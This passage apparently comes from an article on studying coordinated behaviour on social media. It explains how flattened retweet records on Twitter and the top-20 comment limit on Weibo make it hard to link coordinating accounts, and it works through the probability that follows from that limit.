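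The data still available can also mislead. When one user retweets another user's retweet, Twitter's records show both as retweeting the original author directly. Di Marco and colleagues had to guess the real path from who followed whom.

Incomplete data harms coordination detection more than methods that judge one comment at a time, because linking two accounts requires seeing comments from both. On Weibo, Yang and Xu could collect only the top 20 comments under each post. If each thread had 200 comments and the 20 visible ones were a random selection, a researcher would see both A's and B's comments on a given post about 1 per cent of the time, and on all three county posts about one time in a million.
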